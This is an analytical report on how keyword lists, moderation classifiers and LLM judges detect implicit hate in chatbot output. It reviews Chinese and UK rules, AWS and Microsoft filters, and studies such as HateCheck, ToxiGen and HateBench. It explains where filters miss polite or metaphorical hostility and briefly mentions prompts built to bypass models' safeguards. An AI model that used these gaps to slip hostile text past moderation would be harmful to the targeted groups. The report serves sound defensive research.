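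This limit discourages the crudest use of word lists, but the refusal rule is also weak against implicit hate. It covers questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously induce illegal and unhealthy output, and the model must answer all others. A polite request for reasons why [group] don't fit in may meet neither condition. If the model has to answer it, safety depends on the answer and on whatever filter checks it.

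The standard's legal force is also limited. *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)*, from the regulatory tracker PAI Platform, lists it as a recommended national standard. But the standard supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so providers that need to file have a practical reason to follow it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

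The keyword library seems to have become slightly less central over time. The February 2024 technical document behind the 2025 standard, also available from CSET, had a section on the library in its main text, but the standard moved it to the reference appendix. However, a draft companion standard on training data, also translated by CSET, put keyword libraries and classification models together in a normative appendix, which forms part of the requirements. Both documents treat the two tools as complementary, so a provider that follows them fully will have both.

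### Word lists in Amazon's and Microsoft's products

Bedrock Guardrails is a set of filters from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that companies can place around a language model. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* explains that the Guardrails word filter looks for exact matches in prompts and answers. Customers can turn on a ready-made profanity list, which AWS keeps up to date, and add up to 10,000 words or short phrases of their own.

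Microsoft offers blocklists in Azure AI Content Safety, a service for checking text from any source, and in Foundry, its platform for building applications on AI models. The Foundry version also accepts regular expressions, which match patterns of characters.

| | Bedrock Guardrails | Azure AI Content Safety | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Exact | Listed terms | Exact or regular expression |
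| Longest entry | 3 words | 128 characters | 1,000 characters |
| Capacity | 10,000 custom entries | 10,000 terms across all lists | 10,000 terms in each list |
| What a match reports | The matching word or phrase | The matching term | The name of the list |

The smallest keyword library that meets the Chinese standard would exactly fill Amazon's custom list, leaving no room for the next week's additions.

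The differences in matching determine which metaphors a customer could block. If [group] is a single word, "[group] are mushrooming" fits Amazon's three-word limit. But an exact match would miss "[group] have been mushrooming", so the customer would need a separate entry for each variation. Foundry could match a broader pattern, such as "flood" within five words of a group's name. Amazon also supports regular expressions, but in a separate filter meant for sensitive information such as personal data, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*.

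Neither AWS nor Microsoft presents word lists as its main defence against hate. AWS suggests using them for profanity, offensive language, and the names of competitors or products. Microsoft describes its default classifiers as "sufficient for most content moderation needs" and offers blocklists for terms specific to a customer's use, along with a ready-made list of English profanities. In one example from its documentation, a blocklist named "pizza" stops a prompt. Another Microsoft tutorial adds "bleed" and "blood" to a list, which would block many ordinary questions to a medical chatbot.

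The classifiers are supposed to handle hate. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* includes text that dehumanizes a person or group on the basis of identity in its hate category, and puts humiliating and mocking language in a separate category for insults. The classifier assigns each text a confidence level in each category, and AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains how customers choose which levels to block. The low setting blocks only text rated harmful with high confidence, while the high setting also blocks text rated with medium or low confidence. If implicit hate tends to get lower confidence ratings than slurs, as one would expect, the low setting will let more of it through.

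These categories are broad enough to include the flood metaphor and the mushroom sentence, but a category's definition is poor evidence of what a classifier detects. AWS's announcements don't show whether the filters detect such language either. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) promises "better contextual understanding" in a new version of the filters, but its example is typing errors, which have little to do with implied hostility.

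### What the UK's codes recommend

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services and platforms where users share content to assess the risks of illegal material and protect their users. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice containing measures that providers "can take" to meet these duties, as the responsible minister told Parliament when presenting the latest changes (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*).

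The techniques named in the codes are usually for material that a program can compare with known examples. SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act* reports that the original codes expected high-risk providers to detect child sexual abuse material with URL detection and hash matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal material. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, extends hash matching to more services and recommends it for terrorism content too. It also recommends technology that can find previously unidentified abuse images.

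The requirements for hate are more general. Ofcom expects providers to take down illegal content, including hate, and to maintain trained moderation teams with adequate resources. Providers can choose how to find the illegal content.

Like a keyword filter, hash matching looks for items already on a list. This approach works better for abuse images than for hate speech because a known illegal image is illegal wherever it appears, whereas few words are hateful in every context.

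An earlier draft of the codes included keyword detection, but for fraud. The industry body Innovate Finance objected that Ofcom was prescribing "standard keyword detection" for one narrow offence (promoting articles for use in fraud) when it should have addressed fraud as a whole. Keywords are at least a plausible tool for that offence, since sellers have to use terms that buyers will recognise.

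The codes may soon say more about detection. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology for finding a broader range of harms.

### The practical case for word lists

A keyword list is worth keeping for the hate it can catch, even if it catches very little implicit hate. It is fast, because a program only has to look for matches, but how much time it saves depends on how it is combined with other checks. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the product runs all its checks on a prompt in parallel, so adding a list to a slower classifier doesn't shorten the wait. Azure AI Content Safety has an option to stop as soon as a blocklist matches, which saves time on texts that contain a listed term, but most harmless texts still have to go through the classifier. The advantage is probably greatest on phones and other devices with little computing power, which may explain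 why the Chinese standard mentions keyword libraries in connection with such devices.

Lists are also cheap. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists word filters as free in Europe and basic content filters at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units, each up to 1,000 characters long. Checking a million short answers with the content filters would therefore cost about €259. Avoiding that cost is a small saving for most companies, though it could add up for a very large service. The saving disappears quickly if the list produces many false alarms. The previous section's invented list of fifty ambiguous words flagged 100,000 of a million outputs. Paying people even one cent per flagged output to check them would cost €1,000, about four times as much as running the content filters on everything.

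A better argument for keyword filters is that a customer's own list gives the same result for the same text until the customer changes it. AWS periodically updates the models behind its guardrails automatically, so an answer that passed in March may fail in April even though the customer has changed nothing. AWS recommends that customers keep testing their guardrails. The argument doesn't apply to Amazon's profanity list, because AWS updates that too.

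A keyword list is also quick to correct. Microsoft estimates that a new blocklist term takes effect in about five minutes. If a chatbot starts repeating a coded reference that has no everyday use, the operator can add it to the list much faster than they could collect examples and retrain a classifier. They can remove the entry just as quickly if it causes false alarms.

Lists also provide a clear audit trail. AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord* shows that the word filter returns the exact match, so the operator can tell a user or regulator which expression caused a block. *GuardrailContentFilter* shows that AWS's classifiers return only a category, a confidence level and the action taken, and a block for "hate, medium confidence" is much harder to explain or appeal.

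But this audit trail covers only texts that matched the list. The safety logs that China requires on devices have the same limitation if a keyword library is the only tool that checks the output. A provider could give inspectors years of records of blocked slurs without knowing how much implicit hate its model had produced.

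## Experiments on how much detection depends on particular words

Unlike keyword filters, encoder classifiers and language models can use how words combine, so they may catch a hostile metaphor such as the mushroom sentence. Some researchers have compared these learned detectors with word lists on the same texts. Others have changed one feature of a text, such as a swear word or the name of the group, and recorded whether the classification changed. Learned detectors generally do better than lists, but particular words still affect their classifications, sometimes a lot.

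### A word list against HateBERT

For *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024) collected passages from film and television subtitles and from political forums, and two annotators labelled 918 of them. A passage counted as dehumanizing if it contained an animal metaphor, objectification, moral disgust, denial of agency or a negative evaluation of a group. This definition is broader than hate speech because the target could be a single person.

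The baseline combined a keyword list with the average valence of a passage, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant people find its words. The study compared this baseline with four variants of HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on hateful text. One variant was trained further on 90% of the labelled passages, and the other three on older datasets of abusive, hateful or offensive language.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
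|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keywords and valence | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| HateBERT, trained on this dataset | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| HateBERT, trained on abusive language | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| HateBERT, trained on hate speech | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| HateBERT, trained on offensive language | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The baseline missed a quarter of the dehumanizing passages and raised about three false alarms for each one it caught. The HateBERT model trained on this dataset missed nearly half, but it raised only about one false alarm for every two it caught.

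A recall of 0.75 is high for a word list, and the sampling explains much of it. Engelmann and colleagues collected only passages that contained at least one of their keywords, which were group names, animal words such as "vermin" and "parasite", and words for moral disgust. A list that flagged every match would have had a recall of 1.0 on this sample. The paper implies that the baseline used the same keywords. If so, every passage met the keyword condition, and the valence score alone determined which ones were flagged.

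The sampling also kept some implicit hate out of the dataset. A sentence like "They are flooding in" could enter it only if a nearby sentence contained a keyword. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) cites earlier work in which keyword matching had very low recall on real-world data, which is probably closer to what an operator should expect.

The best HateBERT score has a problem too. If the model trained on 90% of the labelled passages, only about 92 were left for testing. But the paper's unrounded recall of 0.5462 requires at least 119 dehumanizing passages in the test set. Unless that figure is an average of several runs, the test must have included passages from the training set, which would inflate the score.

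The variant trained on offensive language gives a cleaner comparison because its training data came from elsewhere. It matched the baseline's recall with modestly higher precision (0.35 instead of 0.24), but the variant trained on hate speech had a lower F1 than the word list. A learned detector is better than a list only if its training data resemble the texts it classifies.

Engelmann and colleagues also ran the baseline and their own HateBERT on 565,304 unlabelled passages. The baseline flagged 10.6% of them, mostly passages whose dehumanization depended on a specific word, such as a slur. HateBERT flagged 8.0%, which also included subtler passages, such as one comparing the end of a relationship to pulling off a leech.

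### What a word list does to training data

Developers have also used word lists to clean the text that language models learn from. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined the effect on C4, a collection of English web pages used to train T5 and other early large models. C4's creators dropped every page that contained any word from a public blocklist, which was originally made to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

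The blocklist cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so a page's length as well as its content affected whether the filter removed it.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the researchers read 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual.

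The filter also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. These figures are rough because a model trained on tweets assigned each page its dialect, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build such collections.

They did not measure how much hateful text the blocklist removed, so C4 can't provide a figure for recall. But plenty of hateful text remained. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* describes a *Washington Post* audit that found text from white supremacist sites in C4, along with more than 72,000 uses of "swastika". That word is on the blocklist, so the filter may not have removed everything it was supposed to.

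In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) measured how filtering the training data changes a model's output. They trained several copies of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, on a billion tokens of web text. For one copy, they replaced every training example that contained a banned word. For another, they replaced every example that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.25. They trained a third copy with their own method, IF-Guide.

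IF-Guide is based on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a piece of training data counted for slightly more. For each token in the training data, the researchers estimated how much it raised the probability of toxic continuations, then subtracted its effect on harmless continuations. The subtraction matters because common words such as "the" influence almost everything. They marked the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours as toxic, up to 2% of the data, and trained the model to minimise

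loss = −Σ log p(benign token) + λ × Σ log p(toxic token)

The first sum is the usual training objective, which makes the model better at predicting ordinary text. The second makes the marked tokens less probable, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly. A word filter only removes some examples from the training data, whereas IF-Guide trains the model to avoid them.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of prompts and generated 25 short continuations per prompt. One classifier scored the continuations for explicit toxicity, and another, trained to recognise implicit toxicity, scored them as well. The figures below are the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.

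| Treatment of the training data | Explicit toxicity | Implicit toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.585 | 0.548 |
| Word filter | 0.458 | 0.450 |
| Classifier filter | 0.375 | 0.404 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.245 |

The word filter reduced explicit toxicity by 22% and implicit toxicity by 18%, even though a word list can't recognise implied hostility. One likely reason is that the filter discarded whole training examples. People who use slurs also use stereotypes and hostile metaphors, often on the same page, so discarding an example because it contains a slur can remove those too. A filter on a chatbot's answers will miss implied hostility if the answer contains no listed word.

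The other possible reason is that the second classifier also reacts to slurs. It scored all the continuations, including openly toxic ones, so part of the measured drop in implicit toxicity would then be a drop in explicit toxicity. The table doesn't show how much of the drop is of each kind. A classifier that learned to recognise implicit toxicity from examples also misses some of it.

IF-Guide did much better than either filter, although it too reduced explicit toxicity (by 80%) more than implicit toxicity (by 55%). It also made the model somewhat worse at ordinary text. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 51% to 46%, compared with 50% for the word filter. Coalson and colleagues expect this decline to shrink with more training data, which seems plausible, but a one-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the ones companies now deploy.

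### Swear words as a shortcut

Ordinary test sets often don't show why a detector fails. If most hateful texts in a test set contain slurs or swearing, a model can score well by reacting to those words. HateCheck, a test suite published in 2021, addresses this with 29 functional tests, each covering one kind of hateful or harmless sentence. Many of the harmless sentences share words with hateful ones, such as a reply that quotes hate speech in order to condemn it. A detector that relies on the shared words will misclassify either the hateful sentence or the harmless one. Multilingual HateCheck (2022) extended the approach to ten languages.

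*Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates hate from profanity by sorting HateCheck's English sentences into four groups, according to whether they are hateful and whether they contain profanity. For example, a complaint about a late train, with a swear word before "train", is profane but harmless. The researchers tested Perspective, Llama Guard 3 and four general-purpose LLMs with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models did worst on hateful sentences without profanity and harmless sentences with it, as one would expect if they treated swearing as evidence of hate.

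To check this, the researchers replaced the profanity in hateful and harmless sentences with a blank. Every model then caught fewer of the hateful sentences, and Perspective's accuracy on them fell most. Accuracy on the harmless sentences rose sharply, in some cases almost to 100%. The second result is easier to interpret. A complaint about a late train isn't hateful with or without a swear word, so a model that classifies the two versions differently has made a mistake.

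Blanking out the profanity in a hateful sentence can change the right answer. If the profanity is itself the insult, the edited sentence may no longer be hateful, in which case a model that calls it harmless is correct. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this. In another version, they replaced each profane word with a label meaning "profanity", and accuracy on hateful sentences fell much less. They conclude that the models react to the presence of profanity more than to specific words. But a reader can also infer from the label that an insult used to be there, so a careful person might call the sentence hateful for the same reason.

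The researchers also added swear words to sentences that had none. This made little difference to how the LLMs classified hateful sentences, but it caused many false alarms on harmless ones, especially in the larger models. This is fairly strong evidence that profanity sways the models, though some of HateCheck's harmless sentences are about groups, and "[group] live on this street" followed by a swear word can sound like a complaint. Larger models might be better at recognizing that complaint. Because the researchers kept the original labels after the edit, their results can't show whether the larger models did this or simply treated swearing as a sign of hate.

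A larger model can apparently be more sensitive to swearing but less sensitive to signs of the speaker's ethnicity. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added such signs to texts and found that some verdicts flipped, but less often with larger models.

Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the false alarms from added profanity for larger models but often increased them for smaller ones. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, since it told the models to check for profanity or offensive language before deciding whether the text was hateful. An operator who wants an LLM judge to ignore swearing should probably not start the prompt with a check for profanity.

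Giving the models a few labelled examples worked better for detecting hate in a further test on REACT, a multilingual dataset. Most LLMs caught substantially more hateful text, whether or not it contained profanity. Several also became worse at recognising harmless profanity, so the examples may have made them more likely to flag text in general.

Llama Guard 3's results changed least under both masking and insertion, and it also did best on the unedited harmless profanity. Ye and colleagues credit its safety training, which is plausible, but the models they compared it with differ in other ways too. Steadiness also doesn't guarantee high recall, since a detector could ignore swear words completely and still miss a polite argument for excluding [group].

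### Changing only the group's name

Fasching and Lelkes tested a different kind of word, the name of the target group. They inserted 125 group names into sentences built from a fixed template. Each sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by a group and a hateful phrase. Most also had an ending that encouraged hostility, ranging from mild suggestions to specific calls for harm. Every group appeared with the same 7,668 combinations of the other parts, which made 958,500 hateful sentences.

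Seven systems scored each sentence from 0 to 1: the moderation tools of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general-purpose LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The table compares six of the systems' average scores for two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral moderation | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
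| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

Only the group's name changes between the two columns, so the name must account for the difference in scores. Changing it nearly doubled the score from OpenAI's moderation tool but hardly affected the score from Mistral's.

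Whether that is a fault depends on the definition of hate speech. Religion is a protected characteristic and being "woke" generally isn't, so a tool that follows the usual definition should treat an insult to a religious group differently from the same insult to "woke" people. Fasching and Lelkes describe such gaps as inconsistent protection. That description is fair when the gap is between systems, as when an insult to Christians scores 0.97 on one tool and 0.59 on another. It is less clearly fair when one system gives an insult a lower score for targeting a political label than for targeting a religion.

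The averages for whole categories are harder to interpret because the 125 "groups" include slurs as well as neutral names, and several of the slurs are racial or sexual. Sexual orientation averaged 0.82, race 0.79 and gender 0.77, compared with 0.58 for class and 0.56 for education. Some of the higher scores reflect the slurs, so a comparison limited to neutral names would be more informative.

Whether a text gets blocked also depends on the cut-off applied to its score. Mistral's tool appeared to flag texts scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's those above 0.40, so only OpenAI's would block a text that scored 0.5 on both. When asked for both a score and a verdict, the general-purpose LLMs had no fixed threshold and applied different cut-offs to different groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o classified almost any sentence containing certain slurs as hate, whatever score they gave it.

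The study also tested sentences praising the same groups, and these are probably its most useful part for implicit hate. Most systems rightly gave very low scores to praise for groups with neutral names. But Mistral's tool scored praise for white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.02. The sentence structure was positive, so Mistral's tool seems to have based its score on the name and OpenAI's on the tone. Neither the name nor the tone is a reliable guide, because a sentence condemning white nationalists contains the same name, and praise for them may well be hateful, since the *Latent Hatred* typology counts praise for known hate groups as incitement.

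The systems also gave very different scores to sentences that combine praise with a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". For racial slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.855 to 0.998 and OpenAI's tool gave 0.018 to 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes call these sentences implicit hate because the sentiment is positive. By the usual definition they are explicit, and even a simple keyword filter would catch them. In OpenAI's tool, a few positive words apparently outweighed the slur. If tone generally affects its scores this way, it should have particular trouble detecting soft hate.

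The four general-purpose LLMs date from 2024, and their makers have since released newer models, so the 2024 models' scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because an operator can run the same word swaps on a current system in an afternoon.

### Whether models understand metaphor

Studies of profanity and group names don't show whether a model understands a metaphor when no such word is present. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) studied metaphor in general, without any hateful text. They gave seven LLMs pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. For example, "Her mind is a steel trap" implies that she remembers everything. A model that took the trap literally should get this wrong.

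The models did well, and the best, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 92% over five datasets when its prompt included examples and instructions for reasoning. Its average fell to 86% after the researchers had another LLM rewrite the metaphorical sentences in plain language, even though this should have made the task easier.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri explain this mainly by word overlap. In four of the five datasets, people or models had made one sentence from the other by replacing a few words. In one pair, the only difference is that spring comes with all its "blunder" in one sentence and all its "splendor" in the other. Qwen correctly answered that the second doesn't follow from the first. After the rewriting, the second sentence had spring arriving "with its full beauty", and Qwen wrongly answered that it did follow. They measured overlap by counting the character changes needed to turn one sentence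 into the other. In every dataset, the rewritten pairs were further apart and slightly longer, and Qwen did worse on them.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Characters to change, original | Characters to change, rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
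| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

The researchers conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect the scores more than metaphor does. The comparison within each dataset supports this, but the differences between datasets fit it less well. Meta4XNLI, the only dataset made from naturally occurring text, has by far the least overlap and the longest sentences, yet Qwen did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. Some models can evidently handle metaphors without much word overlap.

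The rewriting also introduced mistakes. One rewrite changed a woman from a fashion house's "muse" to its model, so it no longer followed that she was a muse. Qwen gave the right answer to the new pair, but the researchers marked it wrong. Other "literal" versions still contained metaphors. Part of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from flawed test sentences, though it is hard to tell how much unless people check them all.

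For hate detection, the lesson is only that high accuracy on a metaphor benchmark is weak evidence that a model would recognise the hostility in a metaphor it hadn't seen before. A filter checking "[group] are flooding into the country" has no second sentence to compare it with, so it can't use the same shortcut. It could use others, such as the frequent pairing of "flooding" with the group's name in hostile posts.

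### What artificial sentences leave out

Researchers can use artificial sentences to isolate what makes a detector flag a text. In real posts, slurs, anger and hostile opinions tend to occur together, so even with a large collection, a researcher can't easily tell which one led the detector to flag a post. If two artificial sentences differ only in a swear word and the detector flags just one, the swear word made the difference.

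These experiments are easy to interpret only when the correct label is known after the edit. A complaint about a train is clearly still not hateful after a swear word is added. But masking an insult, replacing a religion with a political movement, or having a model rewrite a metaphor can change the correct label. Having people label the edited sentences without seeing the originals helps catch these changes.

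Template sentences are also much plainer than most implicit hate. Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that theirs can't reproduce coded language, new slang or subtle cultural references. Their hateful sentences make blunt claims about "all" or "some" members of a group. A system that recognises every one of them might still miss a question about whether [group] are really peaceful. A detector might also fail on a stilted template but succeed on a real post, where the surrounding sentences make the hostility clearer.

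A detector's score on a test suite also depends on the mix of sentences the suite's makers chose. In an invented example, a detector catches 95% of hate with profanity and 60% of hate without it. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its recall is 77.5%. If 80% of a chatbot's hateful output contains no profanity, which is plausible for a model trained to be polite, the same detector's recall falls to 67% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95%). To predict how a filter will perform, an operator needs a sample of the chatbot's output as well as the test results.

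Training a detector on the test sentences doesn't help much either. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained models on sentences from the HateCheck test suite. The models improved mostly on closely related tests and got worse on ordinary hate speech data, because they had adapted to the way HateCheck's sentences are written.

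## Moderation classifiers tested on text written by models

Most hate speech detectors were trained on human-written posts, but a chatbot's filter has to classify text from a language model. Researchers have built several benchmarks from model-written text to test detectors. The better detectors do fairly well on openly hateful text, and many of their errors come from flagging harmless swearing. They miss a lot of politely worded hostility, though probably less than the main reported figures suggest.

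### Using a language model to write the examples

For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, an early large language model, write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. They wanted to fix two problems with existing datasets. Researchers had often found posts by searching for offensive keywords, so only 26% of the posts in one large Twitter dataset and 30% in another had no swear words or slurs. Group names also appeared mostly in hateful posts. In one dataset, over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could score well by treating the name as a sign of hate.

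The researchers generated each statement by giving GPT-3 a list of example sentences about one group, to which the model added another in the same vein. The harmless examples came from blogs and news articles, and the hostile ones came from hate forums and Reddit. The dataset has about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless statements for each group, so the group's name doesn't help a classifier guess the label.

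Only 1.8% of the statements contain a word from a standard profanity list. A keyword filter using that list would catch between 0.2% and 6.1% of the toxic statements, depending on the group. But the list covers only profanity and slurs, so some of the statements the filter misses may still be open insults.

The labels are a bigger problem because nobody read all the statements. A statement counts as toxic if GPT-3 wrote it in response to toxic examples. When people rated a sample from 62 toxic prompts, they judged only 68% of the statements toxic. A detector that always agreed with these raters would therefore appear to miss about a third of the toxic statements. For harmless prompts, the raters agreed with 95% of the labels. These figures are for the method that produced 95% of the dataset. Hartvigsen and colleagues designed the remaining 5% to mislead an existing classifier, and the raters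 agreed with only 40% of the toxic labels in that part.

The researchers also made a test set of 792 statements that people had rated, which gives a sounder measure. For 90% of the statements, most raters thought the author was human. Raters found the statements about equally harmful whether they imagined a human or an AI author, which gives some support to holding human and AI text to the same standard.

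ToxiGen's main contribution was to show that machine-written examples can improve a classifier. Hartvigsen and colleagues compared the scores of two encoder classifiers, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa, before and after training them on ToxiGen. The scores below are AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

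| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Social Bias Frames (human-written) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Latent Hatred (human-written) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate (human-written) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen's rated statements | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Both classifiers improved on all three human-written datasets, even though many of their training labels were wrong. They improved far more on GPT-3's own statements. Their starting scores on those statements were low partly because some were meant to fool HateBERT, but that can't explain why their final scores were so much higher than on human text. The classifiers probably also learned patterns typical of GPT-3's hostile statements. If so, a filter trained on one model's output may do much worse on another's.

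### Openly hateful text and harmless swearing

For HateBench, Shen and colleagues asked their six models for positive, neutral and negative remarks about each of the 34 groups, with and without prompts meant to bypass the models' safeguards. Two researchers labelled every answer and a third settled disagreements, so these labels are much more reliable than ToxiGen's. The table gives each detector's macro-averaged F1 on all the model-written text, on text from two of the models, and on human-written social media comments.

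| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
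| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

Every detector did better on text written by models than on text written by people. One likely reason is that the models' hate was explicit. The negative requests were as simple as "Say something toxic about [group]", and the published examples of hateful answers are mostly strings of insults. A good score on HateBench is therefore evidence that a detector catches explicit hate, but only weak evidence that it catches implicit hate.

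Perspective's F1 fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's text to 0.621 on GPT-4's, almost entirely because of false alarms. It wrongly flagged 19% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 54% of GPT-4's. The counts and F1 scores imply that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and 98% of GPT-4's.

Swearing probably explains most of these false alarms. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts but only 17% of GPT-3.5's. In one example, GPT-4 praised women's talent for multitasking in sentences full of swear words, and OpenAI's moderation tool classified the praise as hate. This fits the experiments in which inserting swear words into harmless sentences caused false alarms.

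Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors are less effective on newer models, which have larger vocabularies and write less predictable text. But the prompts meant to bypass the models' safeguards also told them to swear more than twice in every sentence, and the detectors may have done worse on GPT-4 simply because it followed this instruction better. Few ordinary users ask for that, so the drop is weak evidence of how a filter would perform on GPT-4's everyday output.

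TweetHate did almost as well on GPT-4's text as on GPT-3.5's. Its developers trained it on 13 datasets of tweets, where harmless swearing is common, so it may put less weight on profanity. It had the highest precision of the eight detectors (0.892) but one of the lowest recalls (0.808).

The researchers also removed one word at a time from 1,000 texts and measured how much the scores from three of the detectors changed. "Gay" had the largest effect on all three, and many of the other influential words were group names or terms such as "inferior" and "weak". Relying on such words can work well for blunt insults, but a polite argument against [group] can be written without any of the disparaging ones.

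### What newer models refuse to write

The six models in HateBench are now old. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with the same requests and added three newer models. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 321 hateful texts in the original study, wrote none in the repeat, and GPT-3.5's total fell from 1,079 to 455. Of the added models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-20B also wrote none, but Mistral-7B wrote 1,253, which was 68% of its answers and more than any other model in the study.

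GPT-5 nano refused 1,521 of its 1,836 requests. A total of 1,530 requests either included a prompt meant to bypass its safeguards (1,224) or asked plainly for something negative (306), so the model seems to have refused almost everything except plain requests for a positive or neutral remark. That is good behaviour, but it means that blunt requests can no longer produce the hateful text needed to test detectors on such a model. The result also doesn't show whether GPT-5 nano would write implicit hate if asked more politely.

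Becker and colleagues couldn't label all 16,524 answers by hand, so they used GPT-5 mini as an LLM judge. On the original HateBench texts, its labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless, so it overstated hate more often than it missed it. The researchers also labelled 100 answers from each model themselves, and their labels for GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-20B all matched the judge's. But both models refused about 83% of requests, so only about 17 answers in each sample would not have been refusals.

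The choice of judge also affected how the detectors ranked. Omni-moderation, OpenAI's newer moderation model, came first on the new texts with an F1 of 0.891, ahead of TweetHate at 0.824. Becker and colleagues suspect that it benefited from labels supplied by another OpenAI model. This seems right, because on the original texts, which had human labels, omni-moderation scored slightly lower than TweetHate (0.838 against 0.844). Like its predecessor, omni-moderation did much worse on GPT-4's original texts (0.658) than on GPT-3.5's (0.941).

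All these scores are slightly higher than an operator should expect, because the researchers gave each detector the threshold that maximised its F1 on the test texts. An operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the texts. This matters little for TweetHate, whose F1 stayed nearly the same over a wide range of thresholds, but more for Perspective and omni-moderation, whose scores fell quickly on either side of the best threshold.

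### Hostility in neutral language

Other researchers have asked models directly to write implicit hate. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) found that five classifiers missed between 58% and 97% of the implicitly toxic answers GPT-3.5 wrote. *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and guard models such as ShieldGemma and Llama Guard often classified metaphorical hate as harmless. These studies show that models can write implicit hate on request, but they don't measure how often models do so unprompted.

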